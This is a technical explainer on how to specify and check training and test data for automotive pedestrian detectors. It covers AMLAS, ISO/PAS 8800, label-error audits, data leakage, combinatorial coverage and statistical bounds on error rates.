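The 50 metres are meant to be the distance in which a car travelling at 60 km/h can stop comfortably if it slows by 20 km/h per second. But such a car stops in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, so it needs only 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in that time if it did not brake at all. The extra 25 metres would give the car 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and react. That may be a sensible margin, but Gauerhof and colleagues do not justify the figure this way. The distance matters for the data because a person 50 metres away is only half as tall in the image as one 25 metres away.

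The data requirements follow from the detector requirements, the ODD and the camera. Gauerhof and colleagues grouped them by four desired properties.

| Property | What the data must satisfy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant (5 requirements) | Images show a road from a vehicle, with British types of crossing and the people who use them, in the format and from the position of the car's camera | Other images do not resemble what the car will encounter |
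| Complete (5) | A sufficient range of environments, pedestrians, distances, degrees of occlusion and effects of system failures | The detector must work throughout the ODD and despite defined failures |
| Accurate (3) | Every pedestrian has a correct label, and each box contains the whole person but is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension | Missing labels teach the detector to miss people, and loose boxes make its position errors hard to measure |
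| Balanced (1) | Comparable numbers of samples for each relevant class and feature | The detector should not neglect rare cases |

The requirements for the boxes, for example, follow from the 50 cm limit. If an annotator left an arm outside the box, a detector could match the label and still misplace the edge of the pedestrian by more than 50 cm. A very large box would avoid this but mark free road as occupied, which is why there is also a 10% limit.

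However, the boxes give only the position within the image. If the software estimated distance from the height of a box, a box 10% too tall would make a pedestrian at 50 metres seem about 4.5 metres closer. A stereo camera can measure distance without using box height, but then the data would need distance labels, which none of the 14 requirements mentions.

All five completeness requirements ask for a "sufficient" range without giving a number. An assessor can trace each one to the vehicle requirement but cannot tell from the wording whether a dataset meets it.

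### What the crossing experiment showed

Gauerhof and colleagues compared the requirements with JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians recorded during 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe. JAAD did not meet most of them. It contains no British pelican crossings, fog, running pedestrians, people with disabilities or images with simulated sensor faults, and most of its pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues also found too little variety in skin colour and ethnicity, and they could not judge the labels because the dataset's documentation does not explain how the labels were checked.

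They accepted the camera format and position. They had introduced the format requirement because lenses differ in distortion and other properties, but they compared only the resolution, so their acceptance of the format is doubtful. They also note that the recordings came from consumer cameras.

They then trained a detector on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians it misses, averaged over a range of false-detection rates.

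| Height in the image (pixels) | Not occluded | 25–75% occluded | More than 75% occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
| 200–400 | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% |
| 400–600 | 10.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% |

Size in the image affects the miss rate most. A pedestrian who is 60 pixels tall at 50 metres is 120 pixels tall at 25 metres, and the miss rate for people in full view falls from 46.8% to 8.0%. The calculation that sets the distance at 50 metres therefore strongly affects how hard detection is and which images the team has to collect.

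These averages are not directly comparable with the limit of one missed frame in five. Gauerhof and colleagues could not test that limit because they had no suitable software for tracking a pedestrian through a video. Their experiment shows that explicit requirements expose gaps in a popular dataset. It does not show how much filling those gaps improves a detector's safety, because they did not train a second detector on a dataset that met their requirements.

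### The data stage of AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York turned this approach into a general method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). AMLAS has six stages, from the scope of the safety work to the deployment of the model, and the third covers data. It uses the same four properties and adds a procedure:

1. Write data requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.
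2. Justify in a report why data that meet them make it possible to train a model that satisfies the safety requirements.
3. Collect, process and, where necessary, augment the data, and record each decision in a log.
4. Validate the datasets against the requirements, and explain any discrepancy.
5. Assemble the results into an argument that the data are sufficient.

The weakest point in the crossing example is its requirement for a "sufficient" range of distances. In the justification report, the team would have to explain which range is sufficient and why. The guidance suggests expert review and statistical analysis for this but gives no thresholds. It also states that data alone cannot guarantee that a model meets its safety requirements.

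The guidance illustrates accuracy requirements with a detector that must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. Annotators might then have to record the part of each person's body closest to the roadway. The guidance also cites a medical study in which three retinal specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the labels from the discussions.

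AMLAS requires three datasets: development data, internal test data, and verification data. The development data include what most developers call the training and validation sets. The developers use the internal test data to assess their models. A separate team gathers the verification data, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail. This team keeps the verification data from the developers, who could otherwise train a model that handles those images but still fails on similar ones.

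This division helps with a conflict over how to balance the data. In the earlier example, a dataset that matches the road would have 25% of its pedestrians at night, one split equally between day and night would have 50%, and Salay and Czarnecki's weighting by risk might require more. Under AMLAS, the verification data should focus on difficult conditions even if they are rare on the road. The team must weight the results by how often each condition occurs before using them to estimate a miss rate for normal driving.

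Completeness quickly becomes unattainable. The guidance describes a detector for 43 types of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion:

43 · 7 · 7 · 8 = 16,856 combinations

With 100 images of each combination of characteristics, the dataset would contain almost 1.7 million images, and one more characteristic with four values would quadruple that. The team therefore has to identify the empty combinations and argue that the gaps are acceptable. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, includes data requirements derived in this way.

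### Dataset lifecycle and properties in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 gives the dataset its own development process, which Abbaspour and colleagues describe as a V, like the one for software. Developers write the dataset requirements, design the dataset, and then collect and label the data. They verify the dataset against the requirements and validate that it suits its intended use. They then maintain the dataset, because roads and vehicles change.

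To derive dataset requirements, developers first map each safety requirement for the AI system, and each aspect of the ODD, to the data. They then go through a list of nine properties, and finally add requirements from safety analyses such as HAZOP. To make the properties measurable, Abbaspour and colleagues specify what would count as evidence for each.

| Property | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Written labelling rules, quality checks or a measured rate of label errors |
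| Completeness | Coverage targets, or checks for missing metadata |
| Correctness | Signs that the data correspond to the real-world phenomenon |
| Independence | Rules for splitting the data, and a search for overlaps |
| Integrity | Protection against corruption and processing errors |
| Representativeness | A comparison of the data's distribution with the ODD |
| Temporality | Plans for ageing data, drift and updates |
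| Traceability | Records from which others can reconstruct how the team used the data |
| Verifiability | Objective procedures and evidence that a program can check |

They applied these criteria to published datasets and tools. For four real-world driving datasets (KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open and DAIR-V2X), they found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. A manufacturer that starts from one of these datasets would have to supply the missing evidence for the last three properties, which concern rare pedestrians and wrong labels.

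The list is broader than the four properties in AMLAS, particularly on independence and ageing, but it only names topics. A team has to set numerical requirements for each one to suit its own product.

### Testing three sample requirements

Abbaspour and colleagues provide three sample numerical requirements. One is that the real-world test dataset must contain at least 2,200 frames, which a camera recording 30 frames per second produces in 73 seconds. If 1% of the frames showed a pedestrian at night, a detector could find the pedestrian in all 22 and still have a true miss rate at night of almost 13% (at 95% confidence, assuming the frames are independent).

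Another requirement is at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all fully annotated. In the accompanying tests, 11,000 annotated images pass, 9,000 fail, and 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated also fail. These tests can catch images that the annotators skipped, but a single drive of less than six minutes could supply enough images to meet the requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues say reviewers should ensure that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but they do not show how to do this.

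A useful justification for the dataset's size would start from the detector's required miss rate and the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). The team could train on 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 images and measure the miss rate in each condition. If the miss rate for pedestrians at night were still falling steeply, 10,000 images would not be enough. The requirement should then specify the number of pedestrians and separate drives for each condition, because the total number of images doesn't measure either.

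The most questionable sample requirement limits the occlusion of pedestrians to 70%. Annotators can hardly measure occlusion precisely enough to distinguish a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden, which passes, from one who is 70.1% hidden, which fails. The requirement also says the dataset must "include" samples up to the limit, so a dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view would pass.

More importantly, the cap removes cases that a safety engineer would want to keep. A child 110 cm tall standing behind a car bonnet 90 cm high is about 82% hidden, and may be about to step into the road. In the crossing experiment, the miss rate for pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall rose from 8.0% for those in full view to 25.7% for those more than three-quarters hidden.

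A cap can be reasonable because labels for barely visible people are unreliable. But if the team deletes only the label and keeps the image, training treats the child as background and penalises the detector for detecting the child. The team could instead exclude that part of the image from the loss and keep heavily hidden pedestrians in the test data. If the detector cannot find them reliably, the car needs another safety measure, such as slowing down beside parked cars.

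Gauerhof and colleagues require a range of difficult occlusion cases but give no number. The 70% limit is easy to check but excludes the most difficult cases. A dataset requirement needs both a checkable number and a reason connected to the hazard, and neither example has both.

### Why teams struggle to specify data in advance

Three interview studies suggest that manufacturers and suppliers have the same difficulty. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the Swedish car industry, in seven sessions between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants came from five companies and included engineers, data scientists and product owners.

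About 90% of participants talked about breaking down requirements. One described the conventional approach, which starts from a limit such as one collision in a billion hours and divides it among the parts of an architecture. Another thought this impossible for an autonomous vehicle. Participants could often work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but how accurate the labels then had to be depended on how the software used them. One participant had measured image sharpness objectively and found that its effect on a model's performance was "not at all linear".

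They also lacked a definition of success. One participant asked whether a detector that finds every object is good enough if half of its detections are false. Another did not know how to define coverage for children, because a dataset needs both enough children and enough variety among them. Customers sometimes gave precise annotation requirements but supplied images on which nobody could meet them.

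Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, analysed the same interviews for problems with data and annotation, and presented the results to 25 people at a workshop. Their main finding about labels was that consistency seemed to matter more than precision. One interviewee worried less about a border two pixels out of place than about hundreds of annotators interpreting the specification differently and giving the same kind of object different classes in different images. In the crossing example, the requirement that limits boxes to 10% is much more detailed than the one for correct labels.

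The workshop participants ranked consistency first among the annotation problems, but with only about five of 31 votes. The preference for consistency over precision is therefore based on the experience of a few practitioners, not on a measurement of how each kind of error affects a detector.

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten practitioners and academics, some of them from telecommunications. Six described missing requirements for data variety or missing criteria for completeness. One had been told to collect data under varying weather conditions and asked, "What does that mean?" Radlak and colleagues' sample requirement that lane images cover different road types in differing weather would leave the same question unanswered.

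Four interviewees reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data, and the researchers found that selection often followed habit instead. Five said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance on machine learning. The interviews predate ISO/PAS 8800, so they cannot show whether it has helped. They also come from a small number of companies, and the first two studies share the same 19 people, so they do not independently confirm each other. Still, people in quite different roles described the same lack of a step for turning a safety requirement into a numerical requirement for the data.

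### Specifying data in iterations

Heyn and colleagues recommend accepting that teams can only write data specifications iteratively. Developers often do not know which images a model needs until they have trained one and seen where it fails. One interviewee's team used the model's uncertainty to decide what to collect next. Others said they discovered the limits of the ODD during development, when tests revealed conditions the function could not handle.

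*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), an updated account of AMLAS, describes data as an encoding of the component's specification. It allows the team to revise its robustness requirements and gather more data if verification reveals conditions in which the model violates a safety requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues consider the speed of this cycle a major problem because safety evaluations have to keep up with frequent changes to the dataset.

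Iterative development can break traceability between hazards and data. Developers may add thousands of images because a score improves, without recording which requirement the images serve. They may also rewrite a requirement to fit the data they already have. For example, if the dataset contains no tunnels, they can remove tunnels from the ODD, but this is safe only if the car recognises a tunnel in time and does not drive through it automatically.

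Seven of the 19 participants in Habibullah and colleagues' study wanted traceability from safety goals to scenarios, models and datasets, as well as to code. When a car manufacturer buys data or annotations, another company holds part of the traceability record. An employee of one manufacturer said the company could not simply believe a supplier's assurance and needed to know what data the supplier had used.

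A log like the one in AMLAS can preserve the chain if it records the reason for every change. For the shortage of pedestrians at night, with invented figures, it might contain these entries:

1. The ODD includes night driving, so the initial requirement asks for images from all times of day.
2. Tests by lighting condition show that the detector misses 20% of pedestrians at night, which violates its safety requirement.
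3. The revised requirement asks for 20,000 pedestrians at night from at least 200 separate drives. A series of training runs with increasing amounts of data supports the figure.
4. The team retrains the detector and tests it on night drives that no developer has seen.

The new test drives are essential because the verification data could no longer provide an independent check if the developers had studied failures in them to choose the additional training images. Retraining can also change how the detector behaves by day, so the team has to repeat the tests for requirements that the previous version already met.

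## Checking a dataset: labels, splits, coverage and size

A requirement such as 20,000 pedestrians at night from at least 200 drives is easy to check by counting. But the count doesn't show whether the labels are correct, whether the detector was trained on near-copies of the test images, whether the images cover the rest of the ODD, or whether there are enough of them to support a claim about the error rate.

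### Measuring disagreement about labels

For most labels, the only reference is another person's judgement. A team can have several annotators label the same images independently and measure how closely they agree. For bounding boxes, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two annotators draw boxes 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high around the same pedestrian, one of them 10 pixels further to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6.

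For categories, the percentage of agreement can mislead. If two annotators each marked a random 5% of pedestrians as children, they would still agree on 90.5% of pedestrians, because both would usually choose "adult". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the annotators agree on 95% of pedestrians, κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The labelling instructions probably need a clearer definition of a child.

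Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, used far more annotators to relabel the pedestrians in KITTI's 7,481 training images. Several people first drew boxes around everyone visible. For each box, eleven annotators answered whether it contained a real human, and eleven answered what the person was doing. Multiplying the share who saw a human by the share who chose standing or walking gives a soft label, an estimated probability that the box contains a pedestrian. Disputed boxes received another eleven answers to each question. The final labels averaged 48 answers each, but their 95% confidence intervals were still 0.24 wide. At least 18% of KITTI's original pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate.

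Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, 2026) extended the method to other road users in KITTI and to Cityscapes. They also tested whether seeing a proposed class before answering influences annotators. In Cityscapes, the proposal raised the probability assigned to that class by about 6 percentage points, but they found no such effect in KITTI. A second annotator who only reviews the first one's labels may therefore miss errors that an independent annotator would find.

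### Label errors in driving datasets

The relabelling increased the number of labelled objects by 60% in KITTI and by 5% in Cityscapes. To audit the result, experts searched 600 random KITTI images and all 500 Cityscapes validation images for unlabelled objects. The original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The new labels still missed 11.6% in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes.

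The KITTI figure overstates the problem because KITTI's creators deliberately left some regions unlabelled and told users to ignore them. Penquitt and colleagues also give a stricter count of only those objects that were at least 40 pixels high and on which the annotators largely agreed. The percentages are relative to the number of original labels.

| Error in the original labels | KITTI | Cityscapes |
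|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Misaligned box | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 1.2% | 0.1% |

By this count, misaligned boxes are KITTI's main problem. They matter for a requirement such as locating a pedestrian to within 50 cm.

Label quality strongly affects a detector's measured performance. YOLOv8-L, trained on the original KITTI labels, had an average precision of 74.7 (out of 100) when tested against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Much of this fall probably comes from objects in the regions it was trained to ignore. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and from fourth place to first on KITTI, although Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings remain largely stable across their datasets. The comparison changed only the labels used for testing, so it doesn't show how much training on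 corrected labels would improve a detector.

Software can help find labelling errors by comparing a detector's output with the labels. In the 2025 study, even the best of these methods missed up to 66% of the errors. In 2026, a simple approach worked better than the specialised ones. It took the detections that matched no label and ranked them by the detector's confidence. At its best setting on KITTI, it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its suggestions were correct. On Cityscapes, it found 44%, and 28% of its suggestions were correct. Such tools are likely to overlook people whom both the annotators and the detector missed.

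A team therefore also needs a random audit. It should sample whole images, because sampling labelled boxes would miss pedestrians who were never labelled. It should also sample rare conditions separately. In the earlier example, only 1% of the labelled pedestrians were recorded at night, so a random sample of 300 labelled pedestrians would include about three recorded at night.

### Leaks between training and test data

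A camera recording ten frames per second on a car travelling at 50 km/h takes a picture every 1.4 metres. If a team randomly assigns 70% of the frames to training and 30% to testing, about 91% (1 − 0.3²) of the test frames will have an adjacent frame in the training set. The detector can then do well on the test by memorising the scene.

*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten practitioners, including an engineer at a carmaker who described making exactly this 70/30 split. Another cause of leakage was repeatedly re-splitting the data, which leaves no valid test set because every image has been in the training set at some point. All six participants who prepared data or developed models had encountered leakage, though those who encountered it in industry said they caught it in pilot projects. One warning sign was surprisingly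 good performance in situations for which the team had little data. One system designer did not consider leakage at all because it seemed to be an implementation matter.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured the effect of data leakage using Cirrus, a dataset of seven driving sequences. They trained a detector on five sequences and tested it on the other two, which contained 1,790 images. Then they replaced some training images with copies of test images and repeated the experiment ten times at each level of leakage. Without leakage, the mean average precision was 0.486. It rose to 0.595 when 10% of the test images had leaked, to 0.701 at 20%, and to 0.835 at 100%. The leaked images were exact copies, so near-identical frames might have a smaller effect.

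The remedy is to assign each whole drive to a single set. A team can then look for remaining overlaps with a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly. The interviewed engineers also compared images using CLIP, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers, and grouped recordings by GPS position. Some wanted a test set that nobody may change.

### Splitting by place

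Separate drives can still pass the same buildings. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined datasets used to train models that draw a map from sensor data. It found that more than 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes were within five metres of a training sample. Some models lost more than 45 points of mean average precision when training and test data came from different places.

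In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found the same problem in NAVSIM, a benchmark for end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into a driving path. In the original split, 89.6% of test scenes were within four metres of a training scene. They made a new split by place, which reduced that share to 0.2%. They then trained separate versions of each model on the two splits and compared them on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set.

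| Model | Score, original split | Score, split by place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

Ego-MLP cannot recognise a place, so its loss indicates how much of the difference comes from other changes in the training data. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a drive in the original training set had passed the same place, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Its plans failed completely in 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%. Models trained on the original split also predicted stretches of road that no camera could see.

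Whether a team needs to split by place depends on the ODD. If a car will operate only on streets its developers have recorded, a test on those streets is representative until the streets change. A manufacturer that sells cars for use on any motorway cannot rely on such a test. Splitting by place also makes it harder to balance other conditions. In the new NAVSIM split, Las Vegas makes up 55.6% of the test scenes, up from 33.5%.

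### Classes, boundaries and combinations

To check coverage, a team divides the ODD into equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs it expects the detector to handle alike. Boundary values are the cases at the edges of these classes. For example, if a function may operate only above a certain brightness, the dataset needs images just above and just below that limit. The darker images test whether the runtime monitor detects that the car is leaving its ODD.

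The following ODD for a pedestrian detector has five attributes:

| Attribute | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 | Day, dusk, unlit road at night |
| Weather | 4 | Dry, rain |
| Type of road | 6 | Side street, junction |
| Occlusion of the pedestrian | 4 | None, half hidden |
| Distance | 5 | 0–10 m, 40–50 m |

There are 5 · 4 · 6 · 4 · 5 = 2,400 full combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces this number by requiring only that every pair of values occur together at least once, for example rain with a half-hidden pedestrian. The number of pairs is

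5·4 + 5·6 + 5·4 + 5·5 + 4·6 + 4·4 + 4·5 + 6·4 + 6·5 + 4·5 = 229

Each sample contains ten pairs, one for every two attributes. The team needs at least 30 samples, because road type and distance alone form 30 pairs and each sample contains only one of them. Thirty carefully chosen samples can cover all 229 pairs. The team removes any pairs that cannot occur in reality from the list.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that a dataset contains. A dataset with 206 of the 229 pairs has a pair coverage of 90%. A second measure is the share of combinations in the test data that are missing from the training data. If it is zero, the team can't learn from the test how the detector handles new combinations.

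Pair coverage can miss errors that need three conditions at once, such as rain, an unlit road and a half-hidden pedestrian. In the example, 30 samples can contain at most 300 of the 1,086 possible triples. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites evidence that testing combinations of two to four values can find more than 90% of software failures, but warns that a fault may depend on more values. That evidence comes from software in general, so it may not apply to trained detectors.

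### Projection coverage

One sample per pair is very little evidence. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) let experts give each value a weight. The number of samples required for a pair is the product of its two weights. If unlit roads and mostly hidden pedestrians both have a weight of 3 and all other values have a weight of 1, the dataset needs nine samples that combine the two. In the example, the total number of samples required over all pairs rises from 229 to 311.

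Coverage is then the number of samples that count towards the requirements, divided by the number required. Surplus samples do not count, so a thousand extra images of pedestrians in daylight cannot make up for a gap at night. Cheng and colleagues give the example of 20 attributes with three values each, which have 3,486,784,401 full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. The method also extends to triples or larger groups. They connect it to ISO 26262, which highly recommends equivalence classes for deriving test cases. Their prototype generated synthetic test images for a system that detects cars ahead, which shows that the method is feasible. The weights still depend on expert judgement.

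A method from aviation also checks how often each condition occurs. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) checks that the data are representative of operation before looking for missing combinations of conditions. The paper's reason for this order is that adding data to correct the distribution would invalidate an earlier check of combinations. But new images cannot remove a combination that the dataset already contains, so the order matters mainly if the method also involves deleting images or measuring each combination's share of the data.

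### Covered categories and uncovered appearance

A detector processes pixels, and two images in the same category can look very different. "Rain at night, pedestrian half hidden" covers both a person with an umbrella behind a parked van and a cyclist pushing a bicycle past a hedge. Two hundred consecutive frames of a single person would also fit the category, and they would satisfy even a weighted requirement. In the NAVSIM experiment, the models did worse in places they had not seen, even though the new split kept all four cities and rare situations such as roundabouts in every set.

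*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that the brittleness of trained models makes it hard to argue that sampled scenarios cover an ODD sufficiently. Combinatorial coverage is therefore better for finding gaps than for proving there are none. A team can improve this measure by counting separate drives, places and people in each category instead of frames.

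### Sampling by risk

A team without time to examine every image can start with the riskiest ones. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026), a study from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, does this for pedestrian detection. GPT-5.5 suggested risky conditions, and a manual review reduced them to six, including darkness, small pedestrians and pedestrians near vehicles. Each condition received a weight based on severity, exposure, difficulty of detection, and the danger that people rely too much on the system. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of the conditions present in it.

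Hüger selected the 200 images with the highest scores from a pool of 1,000. In 98.5% of them, the detector missed at least one pedestrian under a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of 200 random images. Much of this difference follows from the definition, because only images with a risk score above zero could count. Only 366 of the 1,000 images had one, so a random sample could be expected to reach at most 36.6%. The detector missed a smaller share of the pedestrians in the selected images (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%).

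Several of the risk labels also came from a detector. If the detector missed everyone in an image, that image could not be tagged as containing small pedestrians or a crowd, so some of the worst failures may have received a score of zero. The method cannot find conditions that are absent from the pool, which included only two night images. Hüger proposes that teams still report results for such conditions but state that the evidence is weak.

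### How many samples show a low error rate

Suppose a detector has an error rate of *p*. The probability that it makes no error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, a team needs enough trials that a perfect result would have a probability of at most 5% if the rate were *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

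*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, the result is roughly 3/*p*.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Each error increases the number of trials a team needs. To support an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 47,000 trials if there is one error and about 63,000 if there are two.

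The team needs that many samples for each condition it makes the claim about. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for each of the 229 pairs, it would need at least 30 · 30,000 = 900,000 samples in total. To show the same for each of the 2,400 full combinations, it would need 72 million in total.

### When the bound does not hold

The formula assumes independent trials, but a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss the same person in the next. A standard approximation for the effective number of samples is

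*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of frames per drive and *ρ* is the correlation between errors within a drive. Take 30,000 frames from 100 drives, with 300 frames each and a correlation of 0.1. They are worth only about 970 independent samples. A perfect result would then support an error rate of about 1 in 320, not 1 in 10,000.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much this matters for real datasets. They studied car detectors that use lidar, a laser scanner, and reject any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The goal was to keep the share of wrong detections among those accepted within a limit. A 1% limit requires at least 299 independent samples. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames, but they come from only 150 scenes, so the set is large enough only if every frame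 counts as independent. Patel and Jung tested 240 transfers of a threshold from one condition to another, such as from clear weather to rain. They could decide whether the detector met the limit in 168 cases when they counted frames, but in only five when they counted whole recordings.

Using a test set repeatedly also invalidates the bound. Suppose every version of a detector has an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, so each has a 5% chance of passing a test with 30,000 samples. If the developers try ten versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. They could plan for ten attempts by lowering each version's permitted chance of passing from 5% to 0.5%, which requires about 53,000 samples. This correction fails if they study the failed images and train the next version on similar ones.

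Finally, the bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Patel and Jung chose a threshold in clear weather that kept the average share of wrong detections per frame at 9%. In rain, the same threshold gave an average of 17%. A common measure of how well the uncertainty values separate right from wrong detections rose slightly, so it did not reveal the problem. These figures are calculated as if frames were independent, and the rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

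A team needs to limit missed objects as well as wrong detections. Where a threshold met the 1% limit on wrong detections after a change of conditions, the detector kept at most 29% of its correct detections, so the car would have missed most of the other cars.

### Where the component's target comes from

Patel and Jung chose their limits in advance and leave it to the vehicle manufacturer to derive them from an acceptable risk. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. According to the paper, ISO/PAS 8800 similarly assumes that developers start with error rates for the AI component that someone has already derived from the vehicle's risk budget. ISO 21448 suggests such a derivation, but Werling and colleagues find the standard vague about how to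 do it. Like Salay and Czarnecki, they also object to the expectation in ISO 26262 that developers correct every known error.

Their framework begins with a hazardous scenario and calculates the rate of injuries:

injuries per hour = *s* · *b* · *c* · *i*

Here *s* is how often the scenario occurs per hour, *b* the probability that the car behaves wrongly in it, *c* the probability that this causes a collision, and *i* the probability that the collision injures someone. As an invented example, suppose a car meets a pedestrian on the motorway once in 10,000 hours, half of the wrong reactions lead to a collision, and one collision in five causes a severe injury. If the limit for this scenario is one severe injury per billion hours, *b* may be at most 1 in 10,000.

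To verify this directly, the team would need 30,000 encounters without an error, and a fleet would take 300 million hours to experience that many by chance. Werling and colleagues reduce the amount of data by testing redundant parts separately. In their example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. A Bayesian estimate, which allows for the small sample, puts their miss rates at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

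*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 90,000. Testing the whole system without looking at its parts would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

This hundredfold reduction depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If a single cause, such as heavy spray, blinded two sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the system's miss rate would be about ten times higher. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have less than a 10% chance of including such a case. The framework therefore analyzes dependence between sensors separately, then simulates many variations of each scenario to estimate the remaining risk. A sensitivity analysis shows which uncertainties affect the result most, so the team knows where to improve the system or collect more data.

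The framework provides the link between vehicle risk and component performance that Werling and colleagues found missing, and BMW used it to obtain approval for a real product. But the published examples use simplified numbers, so outsiders cannot use them to judge how safe the system is. A traffic-jam function also has a much narrower ODD than a car that drives through a city.

### Synthetic data and simulation

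Simulation can produce combinations that are rare or dangerous on the road, and it provides the exact position of every pedestrian in each image. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend synthetic data where a dataset lacks such combinations. They cite Adver-City, a dataset that uses a driving simulator to recreate dangerous road layouts from accident reports, with added glare and fog. Heyn and colleagues report that practitioners considered simulated data more important than data from planned test drives, based on a workshop vote in which simulation received about four of 46 votes and test drives about one.

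A synthetic image can fill an empty cell in a coverage table without improving the detector's performance on real roads. To check whether synthetic images help, a team could train one detector on real images only and another on the same images plus synthetic images of pedestrians at night, then test both on real drives by day and night. The synthetic images help only if the second detector misses fewer real pedestrians at night and does no worse by day.

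If a team tests a detector in simulation, 30,000 encounters without an error support a claim only about its error rate in the simulator. To check directly that the real error rate is equally low, the team would need 30,000 real encounters, which the simulation was meant to replace. The team needs far less data to compare more frequent results, such as the distance at which the detector first recognises a pedestrian on a test track and in a simulated copy of the track. If these distances agree across many conditions, the simulator is more credible, but rare errors could still differ.

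Measurements on real recordings and on partly artificial scenes have led researchers to different conclusions. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from NAVSIM's training data and found that DrivoR's score did not drop on a benchmark that includes computer-rendered scenes. They concluded that models were unlikely to rely on memorised places. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models on real recordings, and both lost about 11 points on scenes from Pittsburgh. The two studies used different models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of rendering, and Poh and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold for rendered scenes.

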